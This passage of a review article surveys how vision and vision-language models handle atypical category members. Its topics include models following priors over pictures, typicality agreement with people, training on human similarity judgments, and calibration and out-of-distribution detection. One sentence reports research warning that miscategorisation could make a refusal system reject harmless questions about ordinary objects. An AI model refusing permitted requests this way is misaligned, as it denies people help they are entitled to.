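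*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) offers weaker evidence for the same view. When three models answered each question eight times instead of once, the chance that at least one answer was right rose by 15–22 percentage points. The paper concludes that models register the evidence and suppress it, but eight tries would also help a model that was partly guessing.

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism, based on 11 open models with eight different designs. Its main pictures come from WHOOPS, a collection of artificial images that defy common sense. In one, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder, and the model must complete a statement about what sits there. The study kept only the cases in which the model gave the usual answer ("parrot") without the picture. With the picture, the models preferred the correct answer in 64–82%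 of cases and the usual answer in the rest.

They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this formula to the results:

log-odds that the picture wins = a × log τ − b × π + c.

Here τ measures how clear the picture is, from 1 for an untouched picture down to 1/(1 + σ²) for one with blur of radius σ. The strength of the prior, π, is how strongly the model prefers the usual answer without a picture, relative to the average case. The weights a and b set how much clarity and the prior matter, and c is a constant. For LLaVA-1.5, a was 0.31 and b was 0.22. Blur of radius 8 makes τ equal to 1/65, which lowers the log-odds that the model answers from the picture by about 1.3. A 73% chance would fall to about 43%. A prior one unit stronger than average would instead lower the 73% to about 69%.

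The two effects are additive, so blur lowers the log-odds by about the same amount whether the prior is weak or strong. Both weights were reliably above zero in 10 of the 11 models. But clarity and prior strength together explained only 3–10% of the variation between cases, so the formula describes two general tendencies but predicts individual answers poorly.

Vankadaru and DuTell traced where the evidence travels inside a model by running the model on a colour picture and replacing its internal activity in one group of layers with the activity from a greyscale copy, which gives weaker evidence. If this changed the answer as much as showing the greyscale picture itself, the evidence must have been passing through the part they replaced. The evidence was at the positions that hold the picture in the early layers, and later at the position where the model produces its answer. The switch came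 between 53% and 74% of the way through the network in all 11 models.

In most models, a small set of attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another, then carries the visual evidence into the answer. In seven of the eight designs, disabling the 20 most important heads reversed 4–25% of the decisions in which the model had followed the picture. Tripling the heads' effect corrected only 12–33% of the cases in which the model had followed its prior. This gain didn't transfer well to a second collection of pictures, where amplifying the same heads did better than amplifying random ones in only five of nine models.

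The models used the same route when the picture agreed with the prior, so there seems to be no separate component that overrides pictures and could be removed by an engineer. This makes a simple repair unlikely.

### The newest models tested

In November 2026, Vankadaru and DuTell also ran three recent commercial models on the WHOOPS pictures. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that matched the picture instead of the usual answer.

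| Model | Clear picture | Strong blur | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0% | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1% | 90.8% | 92.4% |

These results are clearly better than the open models' 64–82%, and they come from models running at or near their lowest reasoning settings. However, the test covered only about 300 pictures per model, and the researchers left out the 10–12% of replies to clear pictures that matched neither expected answer. Counting all of those replies as errors would lower the scores to roughly 80–85%. The pictures have been public since 2023, so the models may have been trained on them. The researchers couldn't examine these models' internal workings or measure their priors directly, so they used the open models' average priors.

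More importantly, naming an eagle is easier than noticing a missing leg, because an eagle's whole body looks different from a parrot's, while a three-legged dog looks almost exactly like a four-legged one. These scores therefore don't show that the newest models would do well on CounterCount, but they do suggest that the near-total failures of 2025 are a poor guide to current models when the unusual feature is large and distinctive.

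### Whether a closer look or worked examples help

Many current systems can crop or enlarge part of an image before answering. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this could help on PriVE-Bench, a collection of 1,469 edited images of objects, logos, brain scans and other subjects. They cropped and enlarged the relevant parts themselves, so a model didn't have to work out where to look.

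GPT-5 scored 46.7% on the edited images, and crops raised this by 4.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 46.6% and gained 11.8 points from enlargements. For the six open models, the better of the two aids changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. On average, both aids reduced counting accuracy, enlargement by about three points and cropping by more. The main questions began with a reminder of the usual fact, so the scores probably exaggerate how often models follow the prior in ordinary use.

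When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools to crop and zoom, it used them on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by about two points. Removing the background helped much more, raising the average accuracy of their five models from 17% to 38%, possibly because a crop often leaves the object recognisable, while removing its surroundings can hide what it is and so weaken the models' expectation of its usual features.

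Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models up to 32 worked examples, each a picture with the correct answer, before each question. Where possible, half the pictures were ordinary and half edited. The tasks included counting legs, naming the colour of oddly coloured animals and naming the shape of altered traffic signs. With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, gained 27.2 points on edited images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The gain on edited images was much larger than any in CounterCount and required no retraining. It also shows that many of the original errors were not failures of vision.

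Examples and hints help some models more than others. Vo and colleagues showed two models one normal and one five-legged animal as examples. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25%, and to 61% when the researchers also said that the labels were correct and that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. With the same steps, o4-mini's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%.

### The case for trusting the prior

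Five-legged dogs are very rare, and a picture that seems to show one more likely contains a second dog, a shadow or a trick. A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a dog has will almost always be right. On this view, the tests penalise models for a sensible assumption.

Some arithmetic shows when the habit is sensible. Let r be the share of dogs that have three legs, h the chance that a model counts three when there are three, and f the chance that it counts three when there are four. If the model counts three, the probability that the dog really has three legs is

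rh / (rh + (1 − r)f).

Suppose that one dog in 1,000 has three legs, and that the model counts the legs of these dogs correctly 95% of the time. If it also miscounts one normal dog in 50 as three-legged, the probability that a dog it counts as three-legged really has three legs is only about 5%, and it should ignore its count. If it miscounts only one normal dog in 10,000 this way, the probability is about 90%, and it should trust the count. So the more accurately a model counts, the less it should rely on its prior expectation that dogs have four legs.

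People behave roughly as this suggests. In the study by Vo and colleagues, people who saw an edited animal for a fifth of a second gave the usual number 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who saw it for two seconds. Models also rely more on the prior when a picture is blurred, as they should, but many still follow it when the picture is perfectly clear. If a model counts badly, following the prior may be the best available policy, but the underlying problem is then its poor counting.

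The objection is also much weaker for missing parts than for extra ones. Three-legged dogs, tailless cats, people with missing fingers and patients with unusual anatomy all exist, and the models CounterCount tested did worst when something was missing. These errors are partly excusable because one leg often hides another in ordinary photographs, so inferring a fourth leg from three visible ones is usually correct. But CounterCount checked that each change was visible, and people had little trouble with the pictures.

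Edited images might mislead because models may treat images so unlike their training data differently. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this doubt in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, and used pictures with natural captions instead of constructed contradictions. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model must complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Small open models sometimes answered "volleyball", as they would without the picture. When they made such errors, the models could usually confirm in a separate question that the picture showed the right thing (64–93%, depending on the model). They were much worse at rejecting false descriptions, such as that the women were playing volleyball (16–30% correct), probably in part because vision-language models tend to say yes to any question. The result still suggests that priors override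 pictures of possible scenes too.

People rarely ask how many legs a dog has when it has four, so the pictures that come with that question are likely to include a higher share of unusual dogs than photographs in general. A prior learned from ordinary photographs and text will therefore be too strong. If a model always gives the usual answer, the person asking also learns nothing that they couldn't have learned without the picture.

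Reducing a model's reliance on the prior can, however, make it less accurate on ordinary images. On the counting task alone, the examples of Wang and colleagues raised the largest model's accuracy by 29.4 points on edited images but lowered it by 6.3 points on ordinary ones. If all errors matter equally, the examples are worth adding only when more than about 18% of the pictures are unusual, since 6.3 / (29.4 + 6.3) ≈ 0.18. Few collections of animal photographs contain nearly that many. But if an error on an unusual picture matters 100 times as much as one on an ordinary picture, the threshold falls to about one picture in 470.

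## Comparing models' categories with people's

People call a three-legged dog a dog, though they may consider it an odd example. Researchers can compare models with people on both category membership and typicality. One method is to collect human typicality ratings and correlate them with a number taken from the model as its rating. Another is to show three pictures and ask which is the odd one out, which shows which two seem most alike. Researchers also ask membership questions, such as whether an olive is a vehicle, or check whether the same items are difficult for models and people. A model can match people well by one of these methods and badly by another.

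### How models rank a category's members

In 2015, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether image classifiers pick up typicality without being trained on it (*Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*). They chose eight ImageNet classes, including bananas, pillows and teapots, and found 16 new photographs of each. Thirty people rated the photographs on Rosch's seven-point scale. For the networks' ratings, the researchers used either the raw score for the correct label or the probability that softmax computes from the scores, and the two worked about equally well.

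The researchers compared the networks' typicality ratings with people's using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With probabilities as the networks' ratings, the average correlation over the eight classes was 0.67 for AlexNet and for a similar network called OverFeat, and 0.63 for GoogLeNet. Averaging the three networks' ratings gave 0.71. Two random halves of the human raters correlated at 0.92, which is roughly the most a model could achieve. An older type of classifier, which used hand-designed features, reached only 0.28, so a large training set was not enough by itself. GoogLeNet labelled pictures more accurately than the other two networks but had the lowest correlation of the three, so better recognition did not guarantee better typicality ratings.

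Agreement varied widely between classes. The combined ratings correlated with people's at 0.85 for coffee mugs but only 0.28 for teapots, although with 16 pictures per class these figures are imprecise. People rated clean yellow bananas as the most typical, while OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly. People also rated plain bed pillows as more typical than decorative ones, and OverFeat did the opposite, perhaps because ImageNet contains few bed pillows. A network's typicality ratings seem to depend on the pictures it was trained on, whereas people may compare a banana with an ideal that few real bananas meet.

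*What is the doggest dog?* extended this kind of comparison to 42 ImageNet networks with a wide range of designs. It used three methods to find the pictures most and least central to each network's categories. The networks largely agreed with one another and with people.

Agreement is much weaker when a category's members are different kinds of thing, such as robins and penguins, than when they are different pictures of bananas. In *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) studied 27 of these broader categories. The human data came from 250 people who had 30 seconds to name as many members of a category as they could, and an item's typicality was the share of people who named it. To get a vision network's rating of robins, the researchers averaged its vectors for at least 20 pictures of robins and measured how close the result was to the average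 for all birds. They treated language models similarly, using the birds' names instead of pictures.

| Model | Average rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (pictures) | 0.04 |
| AlexNet (pictures) | 0.14 |
| ViT-Huge, the best vision network (pictures) | 0.15 |
| CLIP (pictures) | 0.27 |
| CLIP (words) | 0.41 |
| MiniLM, the best language model (words) | 0.43 |
| AlexNet and MiniLM combined | 0.50 |

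The last figure somewhat overstates the models' agreement with people. Vemuri and colleagues combined two models by fitting weights separately for each category to the same human data they were trying to predict, so a model that ranked a category's members backwards could still contribute to the fit.

AlexNet scored 0.67 in the earlier study and 0.14 in this one, probably in large part because the studies used different methods. Lake and colleagues used AlexNet's score for a label it had learned, while ImageNet has no single label for "bird". The human measure also differs, because this study's measure depends on how readily a bird's name comes to mind. People may think of penguins quickly because penguins are famous, even if they consider them odd birds. Text contains much more information than photographs about how readily people think of a name, so the test favours language models. Results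 also depend heavily on the pictures. When the researchers used one random picture of each bird instead of an average, the correlation for one network ranged from −0.25 to 0.47 over 100 trials.

Language models match people's broad categories much better than they match people's rankings of how typical each member is. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with the 1970s data of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers clustered each model's vectors for the items without using the category names, then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. At their best layers, the models averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size.

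Shani and colleagues measured typicality by how close a member's vector was to its category's vector, checking, for example, whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. The rank correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.2 for most models. The highest reported was BERT's, at 0.38. The layers that separated categories best generally matched human typicality ratings less well than the input layer did. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) also found low agreement between models and people for narrower subtypes, such as grizzly bears among bears, using examples that Italian speakers had produced for 187 words.

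Distances between vectors are an indirect measure, however. A model may answer correctly that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, even if the two vectors are equally far from "bird". The method also requires access to a model's internal vectors, so Shani and colleagues could not test commercial models such as GPT-5. Their result shows that these models do not represent typicality as simple closeness to the category's name, but the models may still contain the information in another form.

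### What a typicality correlation leaves out

Even a high correlation would reveal little about a particular rare member. When there are no ties, the rank correlation for n items is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's positions in the two lists. Suppose that people rank 50 birds and put the penguin last. A model ranks the other 49 in the same order but puts the penguin first. The penguin's d is 49, and each other bird moves by one place, so the sum of d² is 49² + 49 = 2,450. The correlation is still 0.88, well above the averages that researchers have found for real models. A serious error about one atypical member has almost disappeared in the average.

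A model could also rank all 50 birds in the same order as people do but not classify the last five as birds. Its correlation with the human ranking would still be 1, because the calculation uses only the order of the items, not where the category ends.

Another problem is that a classification error can increase the model's agreement with people when its rating is its probability for the correct label, as in the study by Lake and colleagues. People can be certain that a hairless cat is a cat and still consider it a poor example. If a network gives it a 5% probability of being a cat, its low rating agrees with theirs, but it has misclassified the animal. In the study, the network labelled a red bathtub a dining table, which was one of the clear disagreements with people's ratings. If people had also considered it a poor example of a bathtub, the same mistake would have raised the correlation.

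Nor can these correlations detect a category that extends too far, because the lists contain only things that belong to it.

### Asking whether an olive is a vehicle

Asking about objects that plainly do not belong to a category can expose that kind of error. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, argue that a model can often answer "Is a car a vehicle?" by recalling patterns in its training text. Few people have written about whether an olive is a vehicle, so the model has to rely more on what it has learned about vehicles in general. Rane and colleagues took the objects and categories from Rosch and Mervis's experiments, paired the objects with both right and wrong categories, and asked people as well as models about both kinds of pair. Six lists of 20 objects allow 120 matching pairs and 600 mismatched ones, so the usual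 questions about matching pairs cover only a small part of what a model might get wrong.

Rosch and Mervis had included "words" among their least typical weapons, but some models counted "words" as vehicles or clothing. Models also classified several vegetables as fruit and objects from other categories as weapons. Rane and colleagues report that such errors can lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks. For example, a system that must refuse questions about weapons would refuse too many if it counted ordinary household objects as weapons.

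Some of these answers are more defensible than others. Botanists count tomatoes and cucumbers as fruits, and a chair can become a weapon in a fight, so the right answer can depend on the purpose of the question. But the human participants faced the same ambiguities and answered differently, and it is hard to think of an ordinary purpose for which words are clothing. Errors like this differ from disagreements over bookends or lions, where people themselves are divided.

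### Texture, shape and size

A learner's answers about new cases can also indicate which rule it has learned. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on texture or shape by making pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but a network may classify the picture as an elephant, as Wang recounts in *Visual Categorization*, a 2026 commentary on research with monkeys. People and networks may do equally well on ordinary photographs, where a cat's shape and fur nearly always occur together. A hairless cat is a real example of the shape without the fur.

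This weakness persisted in 2025. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) describe an odd-one-out test with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most of the tested vision models chose the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as texture and background colour. The researchers found the same kind of disagreement in models trained in several ways, including some trained without labels.

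Children seem to start from a different preference. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small network, ResNet-18. Members of a category shared a shape, a surface pattern or a size. Each learner saw six pairs of figures, with one, three or all six pairs labeled, and then had to pick out members of the category from new figures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the easier version of the task, where the figures in a contrasting pair differed only in the feature that defined the category.

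| Feature that defined the category | Children, one labelled pair | Children, six | Network, one labelled pair | Network, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100 | 96 | 53 | 80 |
| Pattern | 100 | 100 | 68 | 90 |
| Size | 69 | 100 | 91 | 90 |

The children learned shape from a single labelled pair, while the network scored close to chance (50%). The network did better than the children on size. The contrast was greater in the harder version, where the figures in a pair also differed in other ways or shared a distracting colour. There, the children scored 79–94% on shape and 48–62% on size, while the network scored 53–60% on shape and 100% on size.

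These results suggest that children would be more likely to call a lion a cat because of its face, while this network would be more likely to classify it as a dog because of its size. But Qiu and Leong tested shape and size separately, so this is only a guess.

The comparison between the children and the network was uneven. The children's score counted how many of the six members they found, so a child who chose every figure would have scored 100%, while the network lost marks for false alarms. The network always received information about whether the two figures in an unlabelled pair belonged together, while the children only heard "Look at these!" The children also had years of experience with objects. Qiu and Leong leave networks with earlier training for future work, so their result provides little evidence about large modern models. They usefully point out that a network and a group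 of children can have similar average scores but succeed on different problems, so it is better to compare where each succeeds and fails.

### Monkeys, people and networks

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on a large scale in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, the study that Wang discusses. They trained three macaques to sort pictures by dragging each one across a touchscreen into one of two boxes. The monkeys had to work out the rule from the juice they earned for correct choices. Over about 315,000 trials, the rules included animate versus inanimate, mammal versus other animal, and large object versus small object.

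The three monkeys reached about 90% accuracy at telling animate from inanimate within four to six days. Their remaining errors were concentrated on atypical pictures, such as a coiled snake and a roast chicken. The researchers had classed the chicken as inanimate food, but there was some reason to class it as an animal. The monkeys tended to make mistakes on the same pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the held-out subtype test. They trained the monkeys on 100 pictures for each of three rules and then showed them about 1,500 to 3,600 new ones, including kinds of object that had not appeared in training. The monkeys classified 75–93% of the new pictures correctly and did about as well on unfamiliar kinds as on familiar ones, except for fish when the rule was animate versus inanimate.

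Memorising individual pictures can't explain this, because the monkeys learned more slowly and did worse on new pictures when the researchers assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random. A single cue doesn't explain it either, since the monkeys still recognised animals in silhouettes and cartoons, and could tell mammals from other animals 70–80% of the time after the researchers distorted the fur's texture.

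People made too few errors on these tasks for a comparison of accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues combined accuracy and speed into one measure of how easy each picture was. The correlation between monkeys and people on this measure was between 0.30 and 0.43, depending on the task, so the two species agreed moderately about which pictures were hard.

People and monkeys differed on rules that depend on human knowledge. People were almost perfect at sorting objects related to fire from those related to water, and Western cultural objects from Eastern ones. The monkeys scored 46–64% on the first rule and were at chance on the second. Networks without language training also struggled, scoring 53–75% on the first and 46–60% on the second, while CLIP was reliably above chance on both. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' results were closest to those of networks trained only on images, and people's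 results were closest to those of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which had learned to match images with text.

This is reasonable evidence that text adds something that pictures alone do not easily provide, but it does not isolate the effect of language. CLIP and SigLIP 2 were also trained on far more pictures, and more varied ones, than the ImageNet networks. They may resemble people partly because they got more answers right. For atypical members, the benefit of text probably depends on the category. A photograph of a mooncake does not show that it belongs to Eastern culture, so that has to be learned some other way, whereas a three-legged cat still looks much like a cat.

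### Training networks on human judgments

If networks arrange things differently from people, training them directly on human judgments may help. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind with odd-one-out choices, in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They started with THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million human choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. Lampinen and Greff explain that because the collection has so few pictures, a large network trained directly on it soon fits them too closely and loses other skills. The researchers therefore used three steps.

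They began with a "teacher", a strong vision network called SigLIP-SO400M. They left the network itself unchanged and trained only a simple transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the network's vector for a picture. The similarity S between two pictures is the product of their transformed vectors (multiply matching entries and add the results). For three pictures a, b and c, the probability that the teacher treats c as the odd one out is

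e^S(a,b) / (e^S(a,b) + e^S(a,c) + e^S(b,c)).

Suppose the similarity is 2 for fox and cat, 1 for cat and starfish, and 0 for fox and starfish. The starfish is then the odd one out with a probability of about 67%. Training adjusts W and b until these probabilities match an estimate of how people's choices would split for the same three pictures. A penalty keeps W close to a plain rescaling, so that near neighbours stay close together. The trained teacher agreed with human choices 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the maximum possible is about 66.7% because people disagree with each other.

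The researchers then sorted ImageNet's pictures into 500 clusters and drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. They used the teacher, instead of people, to give the probability that each picture was the odd one out in its set. Finally, they trained other vision networks, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities.

Researchers collected new human choices at three levels of difference to test the student networks. The table shows the percentage of choices on which networks agreed with the majority of people, and how consistent people were with one another.

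| Pictures to compare | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Three things of the same broad kind | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two things from one class and one from another | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Most of the improvement was in comparisons between very different things, where the weakest network had barely done better than guessing. (Networks can exceed the human figure because the majority's choice is easier to predict than one person's.) Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better networks had before this training, but clearly worse than the student networks did after it. The student networks also became less certain on the sets of three that people took longer to judge.

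One of the original networks represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. After the training, it represented lizards as closer to other animals. Given one picture of a lizard labelled "animal", the network would then be more likely to extend the label to a dog. Consistent with this, when networks learned classes from one labelled picture per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

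Accuracy also rose for every network on all four BREEDS tasks, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, the photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues selected for their difficulty. Muttenthaler and colleagues say these gains are comparable to those of methods designed for robustness. The BREEDS result needs some caution because the ten million sets of three came from all of ImageNet, so the students had received information about how the "unseen" breeds relate to other things. ImageNet-A is better evidence because its photographs were not in the training set, but many are difficult because of the setting or viewpoint rather than because the animal is atypical.

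The human data contain even less about atypical members. THINGS has one picture for each kind of object, so no contributor compared a hairless cat with a tabby. Where the students place a hairless cat depends on what SigLIP had already learned and on how well the transformation carries over to hairless cats. The method is also strongest at separating broad groups such as animals and food. This would help a network that confused a hairless cat with a piece of raw chicken, but cats and dogs are both animals, so it does much less to determine whether a lion is grouped with cats or with dogs.

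A more direct test would use cases where appearance and membership conflict. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) proposes one as a next step. Two learners would have the same vision network and the same training pictures, but only one would also receive information about how narrow categories fit into broader ones. The experimenter would then teach both a new word. If the examples are a bus, a motorcycle and a tractor, the word probably means "vehicle". If they are three buses, it could still mean "vehicle", but a narrower meaning is more likely. After the varied examples, a learner that uses the relations between categories should extend the word to a vehicle that looks unlike the examples, but not to a non-vehicle that looks like them. After the three buses, it should use the narrower meaning.

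## Whether models signal that a case is unusual

A network that labels a hairless cat "dog" does less harm if its confidence is low, because users then know to check the label. This helps only if the network tends to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

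Suppose a network classifies 100 pictures, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 70% confidence. If it gets 57 of the 60 and 28 of the 40 right, it is perfectly calibrated. On 100 pictures of unfamiliar breeds, it might give the same confidences but get only 42 of the 60 (70%) and 20 of the 40 (50%) right. Its confidence is 25 points too high in the larger group and 20 points too high in the smaller one. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, here 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 20 = 23 points.

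Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration on a rare subtype, a problem that *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) treats in general terms. Suppose a network has 90% confidence in each of its labels for pictures of 1,000 ordinary cats and 20 hairless ones. If it labels 915 of the ordinary cats and 3 of the hairless ones correctly, its overall accuracy is exactly 90%, which matches its confidence, but its accuracy on the hairless cats is only 15%.

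### Confidence on unseen subtypes

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* measures calibration on held-out subtypes separately. The researchers trained five kinds of network from scratch to name broad categories, using the 25 ImageNet categories and the biological orders described earlier, two BREEDS tasks, and CIFAR-100. They trained only the two smaller networks on CIFAR-100. The table gives percentages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and for ResNet-50 on the other tasks.

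| Test | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | Calibration error (points), seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 |
| 25 ImageNet categories | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist (25 biological orders) | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

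Confidence fell on unseen subtypes, but in the table it fell less than half as much as accuracy did. The other networks showed the same pattern.

A network's confidence drops less for a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed than for a blurred photograph of a familiar one, even when the network is equally likely to be wrong about both. The researchers applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to pictures of the seen subtypes and adjusted the severity until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unseen subtypes. Averaged over four of the tests, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9.

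The worst result among the 25 ImageNet categories was for "big cat". Accuracy was 96.0% on the three kinds used in training and 5.3% on the others, where a calibration error of 81 points implies an average confidence of about 86%. Some of the errors may have been defensible, since "cat" was also a possible label. For "dog", which had 117 kinds in training, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% on unseen kinds, and the calibration error on them was 2.2 points. Across the 25 categories, the more kinds the training data included, the less overconfident the network was on new ones (a rank correlation of −0.82).

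The researchers also varied the number of subtypes per category while keeping the number of pictures fixed. Going from one subtype to four raised accuracy on unseen subtypes from 26% to 46% and cut the extra calibration error from 31 points to 23. More varied examples therefore help with both problems, though four subtypes were far from enough.

Temperature scaling is a remedy that needs less computation. It divides all of a network's scores by a number T before softmax. With T = 2, the lion's scores of 2, 1 and −1 from the earlier example become 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 71% to 55%. Developers choose the T that gives the best calibration on spare labelled pictures. When the researchers chose it using seen subtypes, ResNet-50's calibration error on unseen ones fell from 27.6 to 19.6 points on Living-17 and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist. Choosing T using the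 unseen subtypes reduced the error to between 2 and 5 points, but made the network's confidence too low on seen subtypes. Using a different T for each group would require knowing in advance which pictures show unseen subtypes.

Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes also helped, cutting the extra calibration error on the 25 ImageNet categories from 19.2 to 12.8 points. The study did not test vision-language models, which have far broader training. For language models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more confident answers were generally more accurate, but that overconfidence grew as the questions in one test got harder. This is only indirect evidence, because hard questions need not involve atypical members.

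### Why confidence can stay high

Part of the explanation is geometric. The lion example included a classifier that scored animals as face + 2 × size, with negative scores meaning "dog". If the score is the difference between the network's scores for "cat" and "dog", softmax converts it to a probability. A large dog from the training set, at (−1, −2), scores −5, which gives a 99.3% probability of "dog". The lion, at (1, −2), scores −3, which gives 95.3%. An imaginary animal twice as far from the origin in the lion's direction, at (2, −4), scores −6, which gives 99.8%, a higher probability than the classifier gives the dogs in its training set.

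*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large class of deep networks can be highly confident about inputs very unlike their training data. ReLU units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and acts as a linear classifier within each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays inside one region, where the differences between the labels' scores keep growing. For almost any starting input, the network's confidence in some label therefore approaches 100%. Temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a fixed number, only delays this.

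The theorem does not apply directly to photographs because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues tested it on images of random noise. They multiplied the pixel values, typically by about 8, until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident. When they cut the values back to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on nearly all of the images.

Researchers have trained networks to give every label the same probability on noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 80% to 26% without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 pictures, which resemble the training pictures more closely, confidence stayed at 76%. A picture of a hairless cat is also close to the training data, so this method would probably do little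 to lower confidence on it.

Another cause arises late in training. Developers often continue training after a network labels practically every training picture correctly. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that, during this stage, the vectors that the network's last layer receives for pictures of one class converge towards their average. The averages for different classes become equally far apart, so with three classes they form an equilateral triangle. Eventually, the network in effect chooses the class whose average is nearest. They call this pattern neural collapse and found it in three families of networks on seven collections of images. Accuracy on new pictures tended to improve as the collapse progressed.

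However, collapse can remove the differences that would mark a member as unusual. If the network maps a hairless cat to the same point as every tabby, the last layer must give both the same confidence. This does no harm when the label is correct, but if the network maps the hairless cat to the point for "dog", it will be as confident in that label as it is for a Labrador.

Collapse is rarely so complete, however. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that vectors for new pictures need not collapse even when those for training pictures do. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs and trained a network on only the five merged labels. The vectors for each pair appeared to collapse, yet they could recover the original ten classes by clustering the small differences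 that remained. A network may therefore keep information about unusual members even when its confidence does not reflect it.

### Detectors for unfamiliar pictures

An out-of-distribution detector tries to use such information to score how familiar each picture is, and rejects pictures that score below a threshold. The simplest detectors use the network's confidence as the score. Others use the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials in softmax. This keeps the overall level of the category scores, which softmax discards. In the earlier example, a lion and a teapot both got 71% confidence for "cat", although the teapot's category scores were all ten points lower. The logarithm is 2.35 for the lion and −7.65 for the teapot, so a detector with a threshold of zero would accept the lion and reject the teapot. Other detectors measure how far a picture's vector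 is from those of the training pictures.

These detectors were designed to reject things that fit none of the labels, but a hairless cat may look unfamiliar too. A threshold strict enough to reject a fox may also reject the hairless cat, and a more lenient one may accept both. Neural collapse may make this conflict worse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that stronger collapse made non-members easier to detect but the network worse at generalising. They therefore encouraged collapse in some layers and limited it in others. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. However, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that forcing the vectors of each class closer together made detection worse.

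Whether a detector should reject an unusual member also depends on its purpose. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes detecting new classes from detecting failures. If "cat" is one of the labels, a detector of new classes should accept every Persian cat, while a detector of failures should accept only the Persians that the network labels correctly.

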